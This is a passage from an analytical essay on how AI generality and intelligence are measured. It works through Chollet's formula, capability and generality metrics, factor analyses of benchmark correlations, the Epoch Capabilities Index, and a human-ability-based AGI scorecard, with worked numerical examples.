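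If two systems learn the same task to the same level, with ω · θ = 1, a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and prior knowledge of 0.1, the one that needs less experience scores higher. A system that needs experience of 0.2 scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, while one that needs 0.5 scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The first is therefore twice as intelligent by this measure.

Under Chollet's definition, a jagged skill profile is not evidence against intelligence. A system that has practised chess and never seen a set of accounts will be good at one and bad at the other, just as a person would be. Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces for a task, and he counts only the learner as intelligent. A system can also do well on nearly everything and still score low if its developers supplied most of the answers. A language model has read far more text than any person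 could, which lowers its score for a given level of skill. Joscha Bach makes the same point informally when he complains that an intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet.

Each task that a system learns slowly lowers its average, and a task that it can never learn to the required level adds nothing. But fast learning on some tasks can make up for slow learning on others. A system that scores 1.5 on language tasks and 0.5 on spatial tasks has the same intelligence by this measure as one with the opposite scores or one that scores 1 on both.

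Chollet's rules for using the formula are stricter than the formula itself. They require a shared scope for a fair comparison, meaning that both systems can learn all the tasks to the same level. If a model could never learn some task that people can, the rules would exclude it from comparison with people rather than give it a lower score. Someone would first have to narrow the scope, and that choice would decide the result.

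He accepts that part of the measure is subjective. He thinks people can only judge intelligence within a scope they care about, and that for now this means tasks relevant to humans. This avoids the problem of the reference machine, but the tester must choose the values ω(T). The formula also uses the same uncomputable notion of complexity as Υ, so testers can only approximate it.

### How success falls off as tasks get harder

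An average of an agent's success or learning does not show how unevenly the results are distributed. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore split general intelligence into two numbers, capability and generality. They reasoned that no agent with limited resources can do everything, so a fully general agent is one that can do everything up to some level of difficulty. Their measure of generality depends on how sharply success drops off at that level, rather than on how many subjects the agent covers.

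Let h be the difficulty of a task and ψ(h) the agent's average success, from 0 to 1, on tasks of that difficulty. Then

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1 / S

Capability Ψ is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. M is larger when more of that success comes on hard tasks. The spread S measures how far the curve departs from a single step from success to failure, and generality Γ is the reciprocal of S.

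An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond has a capability Ψ of 4 and M = 8. Its spread, √(2M − Ψ²), is zero, so its generality, the reciprocal of spread, is infinite. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 8 also has a capability of 4, but its M is 16, its spread is 4 and its generality is only 0.25. An agent that fails everything below 4 and solves everything from 4 to 8 has the same capability and a generality of 0.18.

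A model that proves theorems but fails at puzzles most people find easy therefore has low generality on this measure, because its successes and failures are scattered along the difficulty scale. However, the measure does not show which kinds of task the model is weak at. If one model solves all the mathematics tasks up to difficulty 8 and none of the language tasks, and another does the reverse, both solve half the tasks at every level up to that difficulty and have a generality of 0.25.

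Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured capability and generality in people, animals and machines. In a test where 496 people traced routes through mazes, capability had a correlation of just 0.03 with generality, which was rescaled to run from −1 to 1. About 13% of the participants did relatively better on harder mazes than on easier ones. In another test, 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but scored lower on generality than most of the people, because they performed unevenly, solving some difficult series of that kind but missing easy series of other kinds.

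However, a model's measured generality depends on how difficulty is defined. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured 419 programs that classify iris flowers, they tried two reasonable definitions of a difficult flower, and a different program was the most general under each. The choice matters even more for language models. A model that fails at very simple tasks has scattered results on a scale based on what people find hard, but the same failures may all lie at the difficult end of a scale based on what other models find hard, which would make the model look perfectly general.

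Generality also doesn't measure how capable an agent is. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 1 gets the same generality score as one that solves everything up to difficulty 100, even though the second can do everything the first can and more. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) had noted the same kind of tie in an earlier version of the metric. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore report capability alongside generality, and the two numbers are meant to be used together.

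### Generality without intelligence

If breadth can be measured directly, perhaps nobody needs the idea of intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue for this by separating three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI. They call them generality, stability and realism, and write each as a way of evaluating a model M:

Generality: E_G(M) = average of f_M(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

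Stability: E_S(M) = F( f_M(t) for each t in a fixed set S )

Realism: E_R(M) = average of g_t( I(M) ) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the distribution of tasks it will be given. F is any fixed rule for combining scores on a benchmark S. I(M) is a list of k numbers that describes the model's underlying intelligence, and g_t turns that list into performance on task t. On the realist view, intelligence is something inside the model that causes the scores.

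A thought experiment is supposed to show that only generality is needed. Three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises average performance across the three sports, and the robot learns to play them all. The second assumes that handball and badminton are the sports that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", but the demands of the sports are incompatible and no finite list of numbers can capture them all.

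The result comes more from the set-up than from any fault in the two rejected assumptions. Unlike the successful engineer, the engineer who fixed a set of two did not know about polo. If that engineer had fixed a set of three, the two robots would have been the same. The successful robot might also fail if the organisers added swimming.

The case against realism has a different weakness, because realism as Dhar and colleagues define it is too easy to satisfy. With three sports, I(M) can always list the robot's handball, badminton and polo scores, and each g_t can return the relevant one. Realism becomes a real claim about the world only when k, the number of values in I(M), is small, such as one number for hundreds of tasks. Whether one number is enough depends on how scores correlate, which a thought experiment cannot settle. The robots show only that a tester can measure average performance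 without believing that anything called intelligence causes it.

Dhar and colleagues also show that averages are inadequate, which is awkward, since they have just defined generality as one. Two models can have the same mean although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore turn to the spread of success over difficulty and cite the 2021 metric, but the formula they print is different:

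S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh, with Γ = 1 / S

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. Apply this to a model that solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond. The average difficulty is H/2, and the integral of (h − H/2)² from 0 to H is H³/12. For H = 2 the squared spread is 0.67 and generality is 1.22. For H = 4 they are 5.33 and 0.43. Both models stop equally cleanly, but the more capable one counts as much less general.

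The 2021 definition does not have this fault, as the same calculation on five imaginary models shows.

| What the model solves | Capability Ψ | Γ, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Γ, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | infinite | 1.22 |
| Everything up to difficulty 4 | 4 | infinite | 0.43 |
| Half the tasks at each difficulty from 0 to 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
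| Only tasks from difficulty 4 to 8 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Only tasks from difficulty 10 to 11 | 1 | 0.22 | 3.46 |

The printed formula measures how tightly a model's successes cluster around their average difficulty, whatever that average is. A narrow specialist that solves only tasks between difficulty 10 and 11 therefore gets the highest generality in the table. The older formula compares the successes with a step function that starts at difficulty zero, so failures on easy tasks lower the score. Dhar and colleagues could fix their proposal by adopting the older formula, and their argument for looking at the whole curve would still hold.

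Their other support for generality is a theorem that testing on n independent tasks instead of one cuts the error in estimating a model's average performance by a factor of about √n. More tasks do help, but the theorem also implies that more questions per task would keep reducing the error, which is too optimistic for a jagged model. An intermediate line of the proof contains an error term that shrinks only with the number of tasks, and the final line omits it. If a model's true scores vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average estimated from nine randomly drawn tasks will typically be off by about 10 points, even with a million questions per task. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it would be off by about 1 point, so a tester needs more tasks to estimate a more uneven model's average equally accurately.

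The approach also still depends partly on stability. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", but someone still has to decide what the sample should represent, including which tasks Q contains and how often each comes up.

### Whether people are general

All these definitions treat generality as a matter of degree. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, denied that general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder, he called it "complete BS" on a podcast and said the term actually refers to human-level intelligence, which only appears general. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

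Two months later, LeCun and his colleagues set out his side of the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required and left them unable to see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Programs that play far better are not particularly hard to write, so they conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by the standards of a species that is bad at it.

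Chollet had collected similar evidence that human ability is also uneven when measured against all possible tasks rather than against other people. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. They solve puzzles easily in two dimensions, with difficulty in three, and hardly at all in four.

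Hassabis replied, with Elon Musk's endorsement, that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, since it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, and with those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that a yardstick should take these limits into account. A laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, so Hassabis's kind of generality does not distinguish a laptop from Einstein. But their own standard also fails to distinguish between performers, because it scores them all near zero. There are about 10^308 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs, and people, dogs and chess programs can each handle practically none of the possible functions on that scale or larger.

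Chollet's comparison with physical fitness seems a better guide. Human bodies evolved for the savanna but can also climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. They would fail at once on the surface of Venus, yet nobody concludes from this that fitness is a meaningless idea. Likewise, it is useful to describe people as "general" when the scope is stated, and much of the dispute comes from leaving it out.

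#### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

LeCun's side also has a mathematical argument. David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem of 1997 states that any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. For example, suppose a program sees the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the fourth. If all four-digit sequences are equally likely, 0000 is as likely as 0001, so predicting either digit is right half the time. The same is true after any other three digits, so a program that continues patterns does no better on average than one that breaks them or one that guesses.

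The argument depends on the assumption that all problems are equally likely. As Chollet points out, the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Most conceivable sequences are noise, while the sequences people want to predict, such as tides, sentences and prices, have structure. Where there is structure, one method can beat another on every task people care about. The theorem shows that learning requires assumptions about the world and that no method is best for every possible problem, but it doesn't rule out a single system that matches people at everything they do, or imply that a specialist must beat a generalist on any particular task.

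Goldfeder and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion by adding the premise that a system has finite energy. If it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks, they argue, it can give almost nothing to each. That would follow if each task needed its own share, but when learning one task helps with another, the same effort serves both. They acknowledge that related tasks can help each other and that training on competing tasks can do harm, so experiments have to determine how much a generalist loses.

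They use the theorem to reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, since no real agent could do well in all computable environments. Feasibility is a fair requirement for a goal, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. Legg and Hutter also do not weight all environments equally, so the theorem does not imply that all agents score the same on their measure. The stronger objection is that nobody knows how to choose the reference machine.

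#### Originality and adaptability

Although the two men disagreed about the word, both said at Davos in January 2026 that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). By October, however, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of an interview with The Wall Street Journal. He requires AGI to have the full range of the human brain's abilities and, above all, original thought. His proposed "Einstein test" is whether an AI given only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 could derive Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity.

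This would be an impressive test of originality, but it measures peak ability. A system could pass it and still be unable to run a small shop, and nearly every human would fail it. The test fits Hassabis's idea of generality only if "what humans can do" means the best that any human has ever done, which is a far higher standard than the well-educated adult in *A Definition of AGI*.

LeCun also emphasizes novelty. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he describes intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training, rather than as accumulated knowledge or skill. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with a related idea, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure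 it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

They present this as a case for specialisation, with the slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. But a system that can learn any human task is general in the same way as Chollet's learner, even if each skill it learns is narrow. The proposal still requires a general learner, though not general skills, and its condition of "any task humans can do" is stricter than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work".

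Speed of learning is measurable without an endless list of skills that a system must already have. But a learner can also be uneven, quick to pick up chemistry procedures and slow with warehouse planning, so ranking learners by speed again requires weighting the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but leave others to define the term.

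## What the correlations between benchmark scores show

Most of the formal definitions don't specify how much weight each task gets, and for an uneven system the choice of weights can determine the result. That choice matters much less when scores on different tasks rise and fall together. If a model that beats another at mathematics nearly always beats it at coding, law and translation too, almost any set of weights will rank the two the same way. Psychologists have studied such correlations in people for over a century, and since 2023 researchers have looked for them in language models.

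### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called g, accounted for the correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later research, which found that the correlations are positive across many populations and sets of tests, that the g from one set of tests correlates above 0.95 with the g from another, and that g strongly predicts school and job performance.

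A common way to extract such a factor is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each test. The analyst rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test marked out of 200 doesn't outweigh one marked out of 20. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from person to person, and this sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the total variance is

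share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

Five tests that correlate at 0.5 therefore give 60%. In people, the share is typically 40 to 60%. Shares from different studies are hard to compare because they also depend on the number of tests. At the same correlation of 0.5, two tests would give 75% and forty tests would give 51%.

Factor analysis is a related method that separates what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, that component analysis does not do this, so it treats the quirks of each test as part of a shared ability.

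Either method summarizes the scores without showing what caused them. Spearman thought of g as a cause, a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, proposed instead that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of abilities. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test uses 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 25, so if all the abilities count equally, the scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Five such tests would give a first component with 60% of the variance, as strong as g in people, although only about three of the 100 abilities contribute to all five tests.

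Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it. The pattern is well established in people, but researchers still dispute whether the capacity exists.

### The same pattern in language models

Researchers repeat the analysis on AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did this with 29 models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but one factor wasn't enough to describe the results. They found three: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). This is some evidence against a single dimension, though 29 models is a small sample for factor analysis, and Kearns notes that the fit fell short of the usual standards in social science.

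Ilić and Gignac used far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard of open models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They then tried to fit a statistical model with the separate abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but according to Kearns they could not get an acceptable one. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance across 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac declined to call it artificial general intelligence because the tests were rather alike, and they expected true AGI to appear in spatial as well as verbal tests. They also suggested that the factor might be stronger in models than in people because models don't get tired or lose concentration during a test.

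Studies from 2026 again found one dominant dimension in the scores of newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyses 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Krakauer's main analysis covers 19 models.

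| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance (factor analysis) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (factor analysis) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% (factor analysis) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% (component analysis) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (component analysis) |

The differences between these percentages come partly from how the studies were designed. By the formula above, Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 would give about 75% in a component analysis, so much of the gap between their result and Zhu's comes from the method. Krakauer's 90% is higher partly because he used only five tests.

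If mathematics and coding are separate abilities, models' scores on two mathematics tests should correlate much more strongly than their scores on a mathematics test and a coding test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The correlation is higher within categories, as expected if the abilities are separate, but the difference is small. Zhu found a similar result. The four benchmarks of paid or practical work in his set, which included GDPval and Terminal-Bench, did not form a factor of their own under the rule he had fixed in advance.

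### One factor, three uneven models

It is tempting to conclude that models are not so jagged after all. Three imaginary models show why that doesn't follow.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 55 | 25 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 70 | 40 |

Each model scores 15 points more than the one before it on every task. All the correlations are exactly 1, so the first component explains all of the variance, and anyone who knows one of a model's scores can work out the other two. Yet every model's best and worst scores are 50 points apart, and the strongest model gets only 40 on task C.

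This happens because the first step of the analysis, rescaling each column, subtracts that column's average, which hides the fact that all three models do badly on task C. After rescaling, Model 1 scores −1 on every task, Model 2 scores 0 and Model 3 scores 1, as if each model performed evenly across tasks. The general factor describes how models differ from each other, whereas jaggedness is the variation in one model's results across tasks.

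Jaggedness also depends on how people do on the same tasks. Suppose people average 60 on each task, with a standard deviation of 20. Model 3 is then 1.5 standard deviations above the average person on task A, 0.5 above on task B and 1 below on task C. On Morris and colleagues' index, its jaggedness is 1.03. Models 1 and 2 have the same jaggedness, so it did not change as the models improved.

Scores can also lack a general factor when the models are hardly jagged. This happens if all the models score within a point or two of 70 on every task, in no consistent order, and people also find the tasks about equally hard.

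Real scores have a good deal in common with the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled, and built a method to predict the missing ones. On a transformed scale, it uses the sum

predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction

In the imaginary table the correction is always zero, so model 1's score on task A is 51.7 − 15 + 23.3 = 60. For real data, Zeng and Papailiopoulos build the correction from two factors, and their predictions then miss by a median of 4.6 points. A model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, including a set of graduate-level science questions and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, predict its other published scores with a median error of 3.9 points.

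Much of the unevenness in current models' scores therefore follows a regular pattern. Buyers can often use this pattern to predict where a new model will score badly, but that doesn't make the model any better at those tasks. The benchmark offsets can't show how much of the unevenness is jaggedness, because they include no results from people.

Correlations are even less informative about a weakness that all models share equally. If all three imaginary models scored 0 on a task D, their scores on it would not vary, so D couldn't correlate with anything and would drop out of the analysis. The general factor would still explain all the variation in scores, even though the gap between Model 3's best and worst scores would grow from 50 points to 90.

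*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) states this limitation mathematically. The number of statistically significant dimensions in a table of scores is only a lower limit on the number of dimensions of capability, because the benchmarks may not measure some dimensions, and others may vary too little among the tested models to be detected. The upper limit is one less than the number of models. The scores of Zhu's 96 configurations have one significant dimension, so by this result the true number is between 1 and 95.

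### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension describes most of the differences between models, a single number can rank them fairly well. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the scoring of modern school tests:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

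C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. This method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks.

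Epoch AI's published index uses an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 results, which use the formula's own units, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, less than half the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Models rarely lead for long. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

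A model with a high ECI can still have uneven capabilities. With slopes of 1, a model with a capability of 2 scores 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and 12% on one of difficulty 4. Ho and colleagues used a single capability number for simplicity and say it can't fully capture what a model can do. The formula's errors show some of the unevenness it leaves out. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did the opposite. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

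#### Whether capability has a unit

A forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects to reading distances off this scale. Under Epoch's formula with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. These values come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumed, not from a measurement of capability. Other curves would fit the data about as well but stretch the scale differently. IQ points have the same problem, since they only place a person relative to other people.

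On this argument, GPT-5's score of 150 puts it ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130, but the scale can't show that a rise from 150 to 170 would be as large an improvement as the one from 130 to 150. Epoch disagrees, because it regards the index as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Ho and colleagues' own results illustrate how much depends on the choice of unit. They estimated that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, which is a straight line. They also found that capability predicts a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate:

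time horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

A steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year. The data don't establish either the units or the time horizon as the true scale of capability.

The objection is serious for anyone asking whether AI progress is speeding up. It weakens the evidence for a general factor much less, because Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 depends only on how the models rank. It also matters for jaggedness, because saying that a model is "much better at mathematics than at drawing" requires a common unit. Morris and colleagues' index uses the human standard deviation as that unit, but this choice is a convention.

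The essay also suggests that models seem jagged because their general factor is only loosely related to the human one. Each group has its own factor because its members resemble each other, and a model that is high on one factor may be in an unusual position on the other. People might seem just as jagged by a bat's standards, because they see very well but are very poor at echolocation. If this is right, the strong factor among models is a different dimension from Spearman's g, despite the shared name and method, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

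### Whether the factor is breaking up

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI has already peaked. He says it was strongest while every laboratory improved its models in the same way, with larger networks and more data, and weakened when they began to specialise with tools, code training and reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following six months and 64% after that.

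The 64% comes from just four models. Their average correlation was 0.43, and the usual 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of that size among four models runs from −0.91 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. When he adds models in order of release instead of splitting them into periods, the first component stays above 90% and ends at 93%, with 22 models. He also ran a standard test that compares each component with components from randomly shuffled data. The test retained exactly one factor in all seven analyses that had enough models.

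A comparison on five benchmarks is better evidence for his view. The share fell from 92% in the first of these periods to 77% in the second, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this drop to real divergence between models, because those within a period are too close in time for general progress to inflate the correlations. But seven models is a very small sample, and there is another possible explanation.

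Correlations shrink when the models being compared are close in ability. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to the task. If G is the variance of the general part among the models and S the variance of the specific part, two tests correlate at

r = G / (G + S)

Now compare a mixed group of models with a group of near-equals, leaving the specific skills as they were.

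| Group | Standard deviation of general ability | Standard deviation of specific skill | Correlation | First component, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 20 | 5 | 0.94 | 96% |
| Near-equals | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 62.5% |

The general factor appears to collapse, even though general ability contributes to each score exactly as before. Similarly, height predicts success at basketball in a school, but much less so among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

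Krakauer's first period included models of very different ability, such as Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of all 19 models on his general scale, and GPT-4, which scores 58 on that 0-to-100 scale. By the second period, average scores on the five benchmarks had risen from 59% to 80%, which leaves less room for models to differ. A narrower spread of scores could account for some or all of the fall to 77%, but 14 models are too few to tell.

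The same reasoning applies to release dates. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that covers several years will show high correlations on almost any set of tests. Krakauer removed this trend by fitting a straight line of score against release date for each benchmark and analysing the residuals. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Some fall was expected, since the trend contains much of the real difference in ability. The size of the remaining share is more striking, because it means that a model that scores above the trend for its release date on one benchmark tends to do so on the others. In Zhu's larger sample, a similar adjustment lowered the leading factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true change could have been a small rise.

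Krakauer also finds that once he subtracts the first component, which represents the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that gains in one area make models worse in another. The negative average is not evidence for this, because the subtraction alone would produce nearly the same number. His five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on some tests has to be below it on others. If the remaining scores on the five tests add up to exactly zero and have equal variances, their average correlation is exactly −1/4. The pattern among the individual correlations may still be meaningful. For instance, competition mathematics correlates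 positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding.

### What the factor stands for

Kearns proposes that the general factor is mostly a proxy for network size. He analysed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks and found that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Size alone explained just under half of the variation in that factor. When he removed the effect of size from the scores on each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

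This shows that size matters a great deal, but the tasks remain clearly correlated without it. Kearns's further claim, that the dominant factor is an illusion, has weaker support. When he added size to his statistical model and let scores rise along a curve instead of a straight line, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. However, using the curve without size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to explain most of the change. His model also predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than the main alternative did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

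A factor that correlates with model size could also reflect general capability, because developers have made models better at many tasks at once partly by training larger networks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, so when they raise it, the model improves at everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on them all at once and the scores rise together. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds.

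Thomson's theory of overlapping abilities suggests a position between them. If coding and mathematics draw on some of the same components, training a model on one will improve the other in proportion to the overlap, but won't improve tasks that share no components with either.

Epoch AI's component analysis of benchmark scores found that the first component, general capability, explained about half the variance. A much smaller second component was on the border of statistical significance. Models that scored high on this second component tended to be good at multi-step computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product,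 which is what one would expect in the contingent world. Epoch considers this only a bit of evidence, and it had to estimate missing scores from similar models.

Other work also suggests that a second dimension is small but real. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found one that separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research. Zhu found that several factors predicted a model's score on a withheld work benchmark better than its average on the other benchmarks did. However, the explained variance rose only from 77% to 81%, and the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

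More analysis of the same kind of benchmark data is unlikely to decide between the deep and contingent explanations, because developers have been training their models on everything at once. Epoch proposes a benchmark for an unusual skill that no model has been trained on. If scores on it closely tracked general capability, that would favour the deep explanation, since the correlation couldn't come from developers working on that skill. If models with very different general capabilities did about equally badly, that would favour the contingent explanation. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. The new benchmarks that attract attention also tend to be the ones that leading models fail. A more direct approach is to train a model on one task and measure how its performance on other tasks changes.

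In the deep world, a weakness that no developer is working on should still shrink as models improve, but in the contingent world it will remain until someone pays to fix it, even if the general score keeps rising. Developers spend heavily on specialised training data, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries, which seems to be evidence for the contingent world. Epoch notes, though, that they might spend the money even if training in one industry carried over very well to others.

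## What tests built on human abilities show

A table of correlations doesn't show a weakness that every model shares, and most such tables include no people. Tests based on human abilities avoid both problems. The tester chooses the abilities in advance, and a model that lacks one gets a low mark for it even if every other model lacks it too. But the tester is assuming that a list of abilities drawn up for human minds also suits a neural network.

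### Ten abilities and one score

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the standard for AGI at the abilities of a well-educated adult. They based their test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities, which psychologists developed from about a century of studies of correlated test scores. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests for people now follow it. Hendrycks and his co-authors selected ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the total score, and specified tasks for the narrow abilities within each. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100%, which they define as AGI.

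| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and dates | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
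| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotating it | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; say which note is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React to a signal; draw circles with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
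| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores for each ability are more informative than the totals. Ten of the 30 points that separate the two models came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 on speed or on either kind of long-term memory, and it still could not store anything new from one conversation to the next.

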